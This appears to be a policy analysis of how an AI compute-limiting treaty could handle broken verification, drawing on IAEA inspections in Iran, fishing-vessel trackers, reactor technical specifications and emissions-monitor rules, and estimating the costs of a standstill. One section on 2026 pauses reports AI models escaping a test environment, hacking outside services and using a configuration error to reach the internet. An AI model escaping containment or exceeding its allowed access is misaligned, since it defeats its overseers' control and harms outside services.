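The IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could put the equipment back within three to four weeks, but by September 2022 more than 12 weeks had passed and it had not been able to. It then warned that even if Iran handed over every record and the recordings were complete, it would have considerable difficulty confirming how many centrifuges Iran had. Three years later the IAEA said it would never be able to restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The table compares some of the checks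 it lost in 2021 and 2022 with others it continued until 2025.

| What the IAEA checked | Date of its last check |
|---|---|
| Enrichment at Fordow | 10 June 2025 |
| Stocks of uranium and fuel | 17 May 2025 |
| Enrichment level, by online instrument | June 2022 |
| Manufacture of centrifuges and their parts | February 2021 |
| Heavy water plant | February 2021 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |

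Until June 2025, inspectors knew fairly well what Iran's declared plants were producing. They did not know how many spare centrifuges Iran had, so they could not rule out a secret plant. For A and B, the equivalent would be knowing what happens in every declared data centre but having lost count of the chips.

### Access since the attacks

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency estimated that on the day the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Since then, inspectors have not been able to confirm where the uranium is.

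A new agreement, signed in Cairo on 9 September 2025, set out procedures for inspectors to return. By November, the IAEA (2025) reported, they had visited many of the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. UN sanctions had resumed in the meantime. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that inspectors had since been able to visit only one facility, the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they visited it again in September, the month in which the IAEA Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

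Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, the pan-Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Four days later, in a joint statement, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

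Inspectors lost track of the uranium because of the attacks, but the centrifuge records had broken down three years earlier. Iran cut back monitoring in response to political pressure in 2021, 2022 and 2025. A country that hosts the instruments and stores their data can always do this.

### Better sealed records for A and B

To keep their records safer, A and B could each send a copy of their power readings, camera footage and chip lists to a neutral country, encrypted so that neither government could read the other's data early. If a party then removed the sensors from its data centres, it could not take back what they had already recorded. The treaty should fix the date or event that opens the records, and this should not depend on a separate dispute such as sanctions.

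Records can help only if they have few gaps, and the gaps must be kept smaller for AI than for centrifuges. The IAEA thought it could perhaps tolerate a gap of four weeks. In that time, A could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with about a fifth of its chips. In six months, the length of the gap at Karaj, it could complete three such runs with a tenth of its chips. A and B would therefore need spare sensors nearby and a right to replace broken ones within a day or two.

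Chips should be easier to recount than centrifuges. Iran built its own centrifuges, so the missing production records were in Iranian workshops. A few companies make most advanced chips, and their sales records could help inspectors rebuild a lost inventory, although they would not show how the chips had been used.

Sealed records also do not stop a forbidden run while it is happening, as Iran's move to 60 per cent enrichment showed, so A and B would need to combine them with a freeze. Payment would be harder to arrange than in the Korean and Iranian cases because A and B would both be stopping and neither is the obvious one to pay, although a treaty could still compensate the party that loses more. Even the suspect attestation reports would be worth keeping, because once engineers understand the flaw, they may be able to work out which were genuine.

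## How do other fields respond when required monitoring stops working?

In 2021 the IAEA had eight days to bargain with Iran before it lost access to its cameras there. Regulators of fishing, nuclear power and air pollution mostly avoid such bargaining by deciding in advance what happens when a device fails. When a vessel's tracker, a reactor's safety equipment or a chimney's pollution monitor stops working, the owner has fixed duties that apply without proof of fault.

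### Fishing vessels that lose their trackers

Large fishing vessels on the high seas carry satellite transmitters that automatically report their positions, so officials can see whether a vessel enters closed waters. Regional treaty commissions write the rules, and each vessel's flag State (the country where its owner registered it) enforces them.

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing around Antarctica. Under CCAMLR's *Automated satellite-linked Vessel Monitoring Systems (VMS)* (2022), a fishing vessel's satellite tracker must transmit every hour. If it fails, the vessel's master or owner must send the vessel's position to the flag State by email or fax every four hours. The owner must repair or replace the tracker as soon as possible and within two months. If the vessel returns to port in the meantime, the flag State must keep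 it from fishing in CCAMLR's waters until it has a working tracker.

The port rule gives a master a reason to stay at sea. A master who returns to port on the tenth day has to stop fishing, but could otherwise continue on manual reports for most of the two months. CCAMLR presumably allows this much time because the Southern Ocean is far from any repair shop. The measure does not separately order the vessel to stop fishing when the two months run out, so the flag State would have to decide how to respond to the breach.

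Only repeated failures lead to an investigation. If a tracker has been silent for 12 hours, the flag State must tell the owner. If this happens more than twice in a year, an official must examine the tracker for signs of tampering, and the flag State must send the findings to CCAMLR's secretariat. The secretariat also watches for gaps and, after 48 hours without data, notifies the flag State, which has seven working days to explain.

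This second check depends on how soon the secretariat gets the data. For most fisheries, the flag State may forward it up to ten working days after the vessel leaves the area. However, CCAMLR's *Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* page notes that most vessels also report directly to the secretariat in real time. ISSF's *RFMO Vessel Monitoring Systems* (2022), a study by a tuna conservation foundation, found that some regional commissions run a central tracking system and others rely on national ones.

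The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), which manages tuna, allows less time. Under WCPFC's *Standards, Specifications and Procedures (SSP) for the Fishing Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2026), the flag State tells the master to report manually every six hours once the secretariat has not received two scheduled positions in a row and has taken all reasonable steps to restore the signal. If the tracker is still not reporting after 30 days, the flag State must order the vessel to stop fishing, stow its gear and return to port. The vessel cannot fish on the high seas again until the secretariat confirms that the tracker works.

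A master gains nothing by avoiding port under this rule, because the 30 days run from the start of manual reporting wherever the vessel goes. The rule's weakness is that the 30 days may start late, because the secretariat has no deadline for trying its reasonable steps.

The flag State can add 15 days in exceptional circumstances, such as a satellite fault unrelated to the vessel's equipment. The master must then report every four hours, and the flag State must explain the extension to the secretariat. The cause of the failure can therefore affect the extension, but not the first 30 days.

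WCPFC has also removed the grace period when cheating would be especially profitable. For part of the year, it bans purse seiners, which encircle tuna with large nets, from fishing around floating objects that attract the fish. WCPFC's *VMS Reporting Requirements* (2018) quotes a decision that these vessels may not operate on manual reports during the ban. An AI treaty could likewise shorten the grace period if verification failed just before a large chip delivery.

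The 30-day rule began in 2013 as a temporary measure. The commission renewed it several times, then agreed to keep it in force after March 2024 unless members decided otherwise. Before that change, a member could have ended the rule by blocking its renewal, but now it has to persuade the commission to change the rule.

### Reactors with a broken safety system

When required equipment fails at an American nuclear plant, the operator has hours or days to repair it. The plant's licence lists the equipment that must work while the reactor runs and what the operator must do if any of it fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2021) is the model text for a common type of reactor. It isn't binding by itself, but the commission can write its rules into a licence, as it did for two Florida reactors in *Issuance of Amendment Nos. 297 and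 290*.

The model text requires two connections to the electricity grid and two diesel generators, which would power the emergency equipment if the grid failed. If the operator discovers at noon on Monday that one generator does not work, it must check by 1 p.m. that both grid connections are available, and repeat the check every eight hours. By noon on Tuesday it must either establish that the second generator does not have the same fault or start it as a test. By noon on Thursday it must have repaired the first generator, unless its licence lets it set a different deadline based on a calculation of the risk.

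If the operator misses the Thursday deadline, the reactor must be in hot standby by 6 p.m. and in hot shutdown by midnight. In hot standby, the chain reaction has stopped but the cooling water is still very hot. Hot shutdown is a cooler state. If mechanics repair the generator on Thursday evening, the operator can call off the rest of the shutdown without a new decision from the NRC.

The deadlines get much shorter as backups fail. If one generator and one grid connection fail, the operator has 12 hours to restore either of them. If both generators fail, the operator has two hours to restore one. If three of the four power sources fail, the operator gets no repair time and must start acting within an hour. The reactor must be in hot standby within seven hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37.

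This 37-hour sequence also applies when the licence has no instructions for a particular failure. Such a rule would be useful in an AI treaty, because its drafters will probably not foresee every way new verification methods can fail.

The rules on leak detectors are a closer match for a broken verification layer, since a leak detector only provides information. The model text requires a monitor in the sump, where leaking water collects, and another that measures radioactivity in the air around the reactor. Some plants must also measure the water that condenses on their air coolers. If the sump monitor fails, the operator normally has 30 days to repair it and must check for leaks daily by calculating how much water the cooling system has lost. If the only working monitor detects radioactive gas, the operator has seven days and must analyse air samples every 12 hours. If every required monitor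 fails, the operator must begin the 37-hour shutdown immediately.

In a 1980 letter, the NRC explained that these rules exist to preserve the plant's protection against a single failure. The time limit therefore starts whenever the plant loses a required backup, whether the equipment broke or the operator took it out of service for maintenance. A missing backup is equally dangerous in both cases, which is a good reason for a no-fault trigger.

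The repair time is meant only for reactors already running. If a reactor is in cold shutdown and one of its diesel generators is broken, the operator cannot use the 72 hours to start the reactor. An AI treaty could similarly block new training runs from the first hour, even if it gave engineers some time before existing work had to stop.

Party A and Party B should probably also copy the Tuesday check on the second generator. If engineers find a flaw in the attestation of one chip model, someone needs to find out quickly whether other models have it too. Otherwise, the treaty might appear to have several layers of verification still working when two of them rely on the same broken component.

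### Power plants with missing emissions data

US air pollution rules let a power plant keep running when its emissions monitor fails, but its owner still needs allowances for the hours the monitor missed. Many plants must continuously measure their sulphur dioxide and hold an allowance for every ton they emit. If missing hours counted as zero, a broken monitor would save the owner money. The owner therefore has to fill each gap with an assumed value, using the formulas in *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

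The assumed value depends on how long the monitor is out and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of the plant's operating hours with valid data. At an established plant, availability is calculated over the last 8,760 operating hours, or one year of continuous running. According to FindLaw's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, the owner must recalculate availability for every hour of an outage, so it keeps falling until someone repairs the monitor.

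In an invented example, a coal plant normally emits sulphur dioxide at 400 parts per million (ppm), or four tons an hour. In the monitor's last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 480 ppm, the 95th percentile was 520 ppm and the highest reading was 700 ppm. With its fuel, the plant could emit at most 2,000 ppm. If the monitor fails for 48 hours while the plant runs normally, the plant emits 192 tons, but the owner has to report more.

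| Monitor's availability | Assumed value | Tons reported | Tons above actual emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 480 ppm, the 90th percentile | 230 | 38 |
| 90% to just under 95% | 520 ppm, the 95th percentile | 250 | 58 |
| 80% to just under 90% | 700 ppm, the highest recent reading | 336 | 144 |
| Below 80% | 2,000 ppm, the highest possible | 960 | 768 |

Short outages require far fewer allowances. If availability is at least 95 per cent and the outage lasts no more than 24 hours, the owner can use the average of the hour before and the hour after. In the example, a 24-hour outage would add 96 tons to the plant's total. But if the outage lasted 25 hours, the 480 ppm value would apply to all of it, and the owner would have to report 120 tons. The last hour would therefore require 24 more allowances, although the plant emitted only four tons in that hour. If availability is between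 90 and 95 per cent, a similar jump occurs after only eight hours.

A very long outage gets more expensive in stages. If the monitor started with a perfect record and the plant never stopped running, the monitor's availability would fall below 95 per cent after about 18 days, below 90 per cent after about 37 and below 80 per cent after 73. Once it fell below 80 per cent, the owner would have to report 20 tons an hour, five times what the plant was emitting. The lower availability would also make the next outage more expensive.

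Owners who have other evidence can avoid the assumed values or use lower ones. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), data from an approved backup monitor can replace the missing readings, but the backup must already be certified when the outage begins. An owner who can show that the plant's pollution controls were working may use lower assumed values.

An unfavourable assumption gives the owner a strong reason to repair the monitor only if allowances are expensive. Sulphur dioxide allowances cost more than $1,000 in late 2005, but by 2012 they sold for less than a dollar at the government's auctions. In the worst row of the table, the extra 768 tons would cost $768,000 at $1,000 per allowance and $384 at 50 cents. The owner also has a legal duty to monitor, whatever the price.

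The lenient rule for short outages also allows underreporting. Suppose the plant's pollution controls failed and it emitted 20 tons an hour for 20 hours. If the monitor was off for exactly those hours, the owner could report 80 tons when the plant had emitted 400. Arranging this deliberately would be illegal, but no one could detect it from the formula alone.

### Comparing the rules

The table uses the diesel generator as the nuclear example.

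| | CCAMLR tracker | WCPFC tracker | Diesel generator | Sulphur dioxide monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The tracker stops transmitting | Two missed positions and failed attempts to restore the signal | The operator finds that the generator does not work | An hour without valid data |
| Grace period | Up to two months, or until the vessel returns to port | 30 days, plus 15 in exceptional circumstances | Normally 72 hours | Up to 24 hours at little or no cost if availability is high |
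| Substitute check | Manual position every four hours | Manual position every six hours, or four during an extension | Tests of the remaining power sources | An approved backup monitor, or else an assumed value |
| Final stop | No fishing after a port call until repair | The vessel stops fishing and returns to port | Hot shutdown within 12 hours of the missed deadline | None, but the assumed value can rise to the maximum |
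| Who bears the cost | Vessel owner | Vessel owner | Plant owner | Plant owner |

In all four cases the owner bears the consequences even if the manufacturer or bad luck caused the failure. This is harsh, but the owner is usually in the best position to keep spare parts, call a mechanic or buy a better device. A's data centre operators would have much less control over a flaw in a chip's design, because they could not repair the chip themselves and might have few other suppliers.

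### What does not transfer to rival states

These time limits can't be applied directly to AI treaties. A reactor can reasonably run for 72 hours with one of its two diesel generators broken because the grid and the other generator are unlikely to fail in the same three days, and the broken generator doesn't make a grid failure more likely. Broken attestation, however, makes cheating more attractive. In 72 hours A could complete about half of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A 30-day grace period like WCPFC's would be far too long if the chips stayed on.

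A and B could not rely on manual reports either. A ship's master could lie about the vessel's position, but a patrol might see the ship, and one vessel can catch only so many fish in a month. B would have little reason to believe A's report that its chips were serving customers. The substitute check would have to come from a part of the verification system that still works and that B already trusts, such as inspectors who can confirm that the chips are unplugged.

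The air pollution rule works only if there is a budget to count the assumed emissions against. A power plant can buy more allowances to cover them, but under a treaty that simply bans large training runs, there is nothing comparable to buy.

A bigger difference is that A and B have no common regulator. The NRC can fine a plant's owner or suspend its licence, and the owner cannot retaliate in kind. If B tried to enforce a shutdown in A, A could refuse or bar B's inspectors.

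The fishing commissions are the closest to A and B's situation, because their members are governments and they rely on each flag State to control its own vessels, which does not always work. In January 2020 a New Zealand patrol aircraft saw a Russian vessel, the *Palmer*, in Antarctic waters that were closed to fishing. New Zealand asked CCAMLR to put the vessel on its list of illegal fishing vessels. Russia disputed the evidence, and since CCAMLR decides by consensus, it could keep the *Palmer* off the list. A would probably go much further to protect its most valuable data centres than Russia did to protect one fishing boat.

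The NRC also gains nothing when a reactor stays shut, while B may benefit from every extra week that A's chips are off, so B might demand more proof than it needs before it accepts a repair. WCPFC gives this decision to its secretariat, which does not compete with the vessel's owner. A and B could appoint a similar body before anything breaks, but its engineers would need access to the chip's design, which the chipmaker and its government may not want to share.

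## What does a standstill cost a party that has complied?

An AI standstill could cost Party A tens of millions of dollars a day because of a chipmaker's mistake, whereas a fishing boat's owner usually pays a modest bill for a broken tracker. A's chips would lose value while idle, its developers would have to interrupt training runs, and its builders might have to stop work. Staff might leave, and customers would stop paying if the freeze covered inference. States and companies outside the treaty would also gain ground, which may worry A's government more than the financial losses.

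### What an idle gigawatt costs

The owner of a data centre has already paid for the chips and the building, so unplugging the chips saves little. A simple estimate of the loss is:

daily cost of an idle site = capital cost ÷ useful life in days + fixed running costs per day

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. Suppose the total is $55 billion, the $35 billion of Nvidia equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts 15. Suppose also that staff, security, insurance and maintenance cost $2 million a day. These lifetimes and running costs are assumptions, but they are reasonable ones. The site then costs:

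$35 billion ÷ 1,826 + $20 billion ÷ 5,479 + $2 million ≈ $25 million a day

The Nvidia equipment accounts for more than three quarters of this. If it stayed competitive for only three years, the total would be about $38 million a day. The saving on electricity would be only about $1.4 million a day if power costs $60 per megawatt-hour. The formula also leaves out interest, which would add about $10 million a day if the owner had borrowed the whole $55 billion at 7 per cent.

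Spreading the cost evenly over a chip's life is a simplification. MIRI notes that chips break down with use and become obsolete with age. Unplugging them prevents the wear but not the obsolescence. A chip earns most when it is new, so a month's freeze probably costs more at a site that opened last week than at one with four-year-old chips.

A company that rents its chips may lose more per day than one that owns them. The AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips, according to Particle News' *Anthropic to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion monthly for Colossus compute*. That is $41 million a day, or $137 million for each gigawatt, more than five times the owner's cost above. The per-gigawatt figure is probably too high, because the deal covers capacity at two sites and the 300 megawatts may not include all of it. Even if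 the rent bought a full gigawatt, it would exceed the owner's cost.

Tenants may have no quick way out of these contracts. Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, almost all for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay some of these whether or not it uses the capacity, and that from 2027 it can leave the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice. A two-month standstill would end before that notice ran out. A government order to switch off might excuse some payments, depending on the contract, but then the data centre's owner would bear the loss.

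### Freezing training or switching everything off

The cost of a standstill depends heavily on what it freezes, because developers use most of their computing for work that doesn't yet bring in revenue. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) breaks down Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and serving free users cost at most $640 million. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

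Anthropic's costs have grown since then. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts the company's third-quarter computing costs at $10 billion and its revenue at almost $17 billion, which is about $184 million in revenue a day. If the split between training and serving stayed the same, Anthropic spent about $72 million a day on training, research and internal use. The table uses these figures to compare three versions of a freeze on a company of this size.

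| | Training stops, chips serve customers instead | Training and research chips unplugged | Everything unplugged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle training and research computing, per day | Little or none | $72 million | $72 million |
| Lost revenue, per day | None, and perhaps a gain | None | $150 million to $184 million |
| Total per day | Mainly the delay to new models | $72 million | About $220 million to $260 million |
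| What a rival could confirm | Very little | How many chips are off | That all declared chips are off |

The lower revenue figure applies if Anthropic saves everything it spends on sales partners and marketing, which was about 19 per cent of revenue in the first half of the year. The computing that serves customers is not a separate loss in the table, because the lost revenue would have paid for it.

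On these assumptions, a full power-off costs three to three and a half times as much as unplugging only the training and research chips. Over 30 days, the difference is roughly $5 billion for one company. OpenAI would be in a similar position. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, or about $137 million a day. These figures exclude the losses of hospitals, software firms and other customers who depend on the models, which could be larger.

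Some of the revenue lost during a treaty freeze might not come back. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue and that many customers can leave at any time. During a freeze, customers could not move to another developer in the same country, which would be switched off too, but they could move to one in a country that hadn't joined the treaty.

The first version is the cheapest for A, and it might even make money for a while. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that demand exceeds its available computing, so the company could probably sell some of the capacity it had been using for training. But B would trust this version least, so it would leave B with most of the risk that the freeze was supposed to remove.

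### Interrupted runs, building sites and staff

A developer with a recent checkpoint should lose fairly little when a standstill interrupts a training run, only the work since the last save and some time restarting. The larger loss is the delay to the finished model and to the products and research that depend on it. Renting extra chips afterwards could shorten the delay, but would add expense. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's short-term computing cost significantly more than its multiyear contracts and was a main reason for its third-quarter operating loss.

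Stopping construction leaves the builder paying for a site that earns nothing. A builder that had borrowed $20 billion at 7 per cent would owe about $3.8 million a day in interest. Chips in sealed crates would also age.

Staff are harder to replace than chips. MIRI argues that relatively few people can advance frontier AI, and that a project outside the agreement would gain a lot if even a few of them joined it. Most researchers would probably wait through a freeze of two or three weeks, particularly if their employer kept paying them. After six months with no date for restarting, offers from abroad would look much better.

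### The pauses of 2026

Several companies have already stopped some of their own work this year. OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and used the time to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring.

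OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. It restarted the run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI described the "great cost and delays" of the security work but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitored, and this computing would still be needed after the pause. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest runs were on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pauses OpenAI described applied to its training and research, not to its customer products.

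The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and some ways onto the live internet, which OpenAI then closed. It also improved its monitoring and its means of shutting systems down.

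Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The company also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

Texas paused grid approvals for data centres pending audits, which slows new capacity but lets existing chips run. The burden falls mainly on developers with unfinished sites. Some could build in another state, but a treaty freeze on construction would have to cover the whole country.

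These examples suggest that a leading developer can stop some training for two weeks without serious commercial harm. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, only weeks after the first pause. The company's growth then stalled, but people familiar with the matter mostly blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. These examples are weak evidence about the effects of a full power-off, since neither company stopped serving its customers.

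The companies also controlled the terms. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the model under its own safety framework and had voluntarily told the US government about the delay. OpenAI could decide which workloads to stop and when the repairs were good enough. In a treaty freeze, B would have a say in both decisions.

On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI was free to continue without waiting for verification. B would probably insist on it before letting A plug its chips back in, which could easily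 turn 11 days into months.

A company that pauses alone loses ground every day to rivals that continue. If a treaty freeze stops them all, each company still pays for idle chips but keeps its place relative to the others. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down the frontier by itself and wants the whole industry to do so.

### Why the same freeze costs A and B different amounts

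A has five times as many chips as B, so a complete shutdown costs it about five times as much in idle hardware. If the SpaceX deal's 300 megawatts for 220,000 chips is a rough guide, A's 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 680 megawatts and B's 100,000 about 136. At $25 million per gigawatt per day, A would lose about $17 million a day and B about $3.4 million. Over 30 days, A would lose roughly $510 million and B $100 million, not counting lost revenue.

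B's most important loss may be time to catch up, which this sum leaves out. Suppose each party expected another 100,000 chips in the spring. Installing them would cut A's advantage from 5:1 to 3:1, and a freeze on installing chips would postpone that change. A loses more money, but it may value the delay.

If the freeze allows some chips to keep running, the parties must also decide how to count them. If each party had to unplug 90 per cent of its chips, A would have 50,000 left and B 10,000. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on those chips would take A 58 days and B 289, so the rule would protect A far more than B.

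Letting each party keep 50,000 chips would give both the same 58 days, but A would have to unplug 450,000 chips and B only 50,000. If each used about a third of its chips to serve customers, as Anthropic does, only B could keep serving all its customers. A's companies would see this as very unfair. But equal protection is the better starting point for a safety measure, and the parties could deal with the unequal burden separately.

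### A lead over a rival and a lead over an outsider

If A and B stop together, A's lead over B should stay about the same. A's lead over a country that keeps going will shrink. In its simplest form:

lead after the freeze = lead before it − length of the freeze × the other side's speed

The speed is 0 for a rival that has also stopped and 1 for an outsider that keeps improving its models at the usual pace.

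*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites a 2026 estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues gave a similar figure in 2025, when they wrote that a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months before a Chinese company caught up. They thought that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last until the next closest actor caught up, probably in a couple of years. If that actor is 24 months behind the United States, a three-month freeze on the United States and China would have these effects:

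| Lead | Before the freeze | After the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| United States over China | 7 months | 7 months |
| United States over the outsider | 24 months | 21 months |
| China over the outsider | 17 months | 14 months |

China would lose a larger share of its lead over the outsider because its lead is smaller, so it may worry about third countries more than the United States does. But if only the United States froze, three months would reduce its lead over China from seven months to four. This makes an unequal freeze much harder to accept than one that causes large losses for both parties.

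The speeds would rarely be exactly zero or one. During a freeze, B's researchers could study A's published work or, if A's models were still available, collect their answers as training data for later. An outsider might move faster than before by hiring staff from both parties or buying chips that A and B had ordered but could no longer install. A standstill clause should forbid chipmakers in the treaty's member states from selling those chips to outsiders, because otherwise the freeze could strengthen the countries it does not cover.

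A standstill of a few weeks gives an outsider without many chips little time to use this opportunity, since even the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* uses that figure to recommend how much notice a party should give before leaving an agreement, so that the leading members could still respond if an outsider began to build. An outsider that already owns 100,000 H100-equivalents is a more urgent problem, since it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

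MIRI proposes keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from non-parties and offering them access to shared computing if they join. It also suggests banning imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. Such a ban fits a training freeze better than a full power-off. During a training freeze, it would keep A's companies from losing customers to those services, but if A's own models were off, it would leave the customers with nothing to use.

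### Reducing the cost or sharing it

Narrowing the freeze would save the most money. If A, like Anthropic, needed about a third of its chips to serve customers, it could unplug 330,000 and leave 170,000 running. B would know that a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP on those chips would take at least 17 days, or perhaps a week with a faster number format. That could be long enough for engineers to produce a software patch. If the repair took longer, A would have to unplug more chips, and a drafter could schedule those reductions in advance. A freeze this narrow would be nearly useless under MIRI's much lower limit.

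Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. A shared fund could cover some of these costs during a standstill, but A and B would have trouble agreeing on who should pay into it. If each contributed in proportion to its chips, each would get back roughly what it paid in. If they split the $610 million combined cost of a 30-day shutdown equally, B would give A about $200 million. Few governments would want to pay a stronger rival to switch off its data centres, although governments will sometimes pay for a freeze, as they did with the fuel oil that North Korea received.

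It would be simpler for each government to compensate its own companies at a daily rate fixed before any failure. Companies could base their claims on inspectors' counts of unplugged chips. The rate should fall as chips age and stay somewhat below the full loss, so that companies still prefer running their chips to leaving them idle. If investigators later proved that a party had planted the flaw, the treaty could require that party to repay the other side's losses. This would be a useful deterrent, but it would often fail because the cause might never become clear.

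A shared fund makes more sense for smaller members. MIRI wants wealthier parties to share costs with lower-income countries and give them technical help, since monitoring is expensive relative to those countries' economies. A country with 2,000 chips in one university data centre could reasonably ask A and B to pay for a shutdown that mainly benefited A and B.

Allowing safety work during the freeze would help keep researchers employed and might shorten it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety during its August pause, and the company said it was moving safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first. MIRI would fund places in safer research for former AI developers, partly to make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

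Safety research often involves training models, and power readings don't show what the training is for. A and B could allow this research at one small site where both have inspectors. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly eight years, so even a dishonest researcher could do little there that the treaty was meant to prevent. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chips could reach it in 29 days, and the inspectors would need to watch the work itself. Research that needs no large cluster, such as designing better sensors or reviewing the broken chip's code, could continue anywhere.

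Crediting parties for lost time could undermine the treaty. If A received an extra chip-hour after the standstill for every chip-hour it had lost, it would get five times as much credit as B and could use it for a burst of training just as everyone was trying to regain confidence in the checks. A treaty that simply bans runs above a certain size has no obvious quantity to credit, and allowing a one-time larger run would defeat its purpose. The parties could more safely extend building permits, licences and approved training schedules by the length of the freeze. Companies would then not lose an approval because of a delay they did not cause, though their chips would still be a few months older.

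## Can a party gain by delaying the repair?

A long shutdown would harm Party A more than Party B, so B could gain an advantage even though its own chips are idle too. B then has a reason to work slowly if the flaw is in its own equipment, or to reject a good repair if the flaw is in A's.

### A simple model

The numbers in this model are illustrative. On each day of the standstill, A loses 30 units of progress and B loses 10. If the parties care only about their positions relative to each other, each day leaves A 20 units worse off and B 20 units better off. Under that assumption, whenever the losses differ, the party that loses less gains from delaying the repair.

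Both parties may also be safer while nobody is training a dangerous model. Suppose each of them values this at 5 units a day:

daily result = safety benefit + rival's lost progress − own lost progress

For A, this is 5 + 10 − 30 = −15. For B, it is 5 + 30 − 10 = +25. If B could stretch a 20-day repair to 90 days, it would gain 1,750 units from the extra 70 days.

B would gain from delay even if it cared mostly about its own progress. Each day of delay, B loses 5 units after counting the safety benefit, while A loses 30. B therefore gains if it values a unit of A's lost progress at more than a sixth of a unit of its own.

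The smaller party doesn't always gain from delay. If B were about to install a large delivery of chips, B might lose more from the freeze than A. A third country close behind both would also make delay less attractive to B. Uncertainty about who would gain is another reason to agree on the repair rules before verification breaks down.

### What would change B's choice

A penalty of more than 25 units for each late day would make delay unprofitable for B. The penalty has to grow with time. If B paid a fixed fine of 500 units, it would recover the fine after 20 days of delay and profit from each day after that.

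The recipient of the penalty also matters. If B paid A 26 units a day, A would gain 11 units from each day of delay and would have its own reason to obstruct the repair. B could instead pay into a neutral fund for verification research.

The treaty could instead let A restart some of its chips while B is late. To remove B's gain of 25, A would have to recover 25 of the 30 units it loses each day, or about 83 per cent. If progress is proportional to the number of chips running, A would have to switch on about 417,000 of its 500,000 chips. That is enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a week, which would defeat much of the purpose of the freeze.

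| Rule | A's result per day | B's result per day |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −15 | +25 |
| B pays 26 to a neutral fund | −15 | −1 |
| B pays 26 to A | +11 | −1 |
| A resumes 50 per cent | 0 | +10 |
| A resumes 83 per cent | +10 | 0 |

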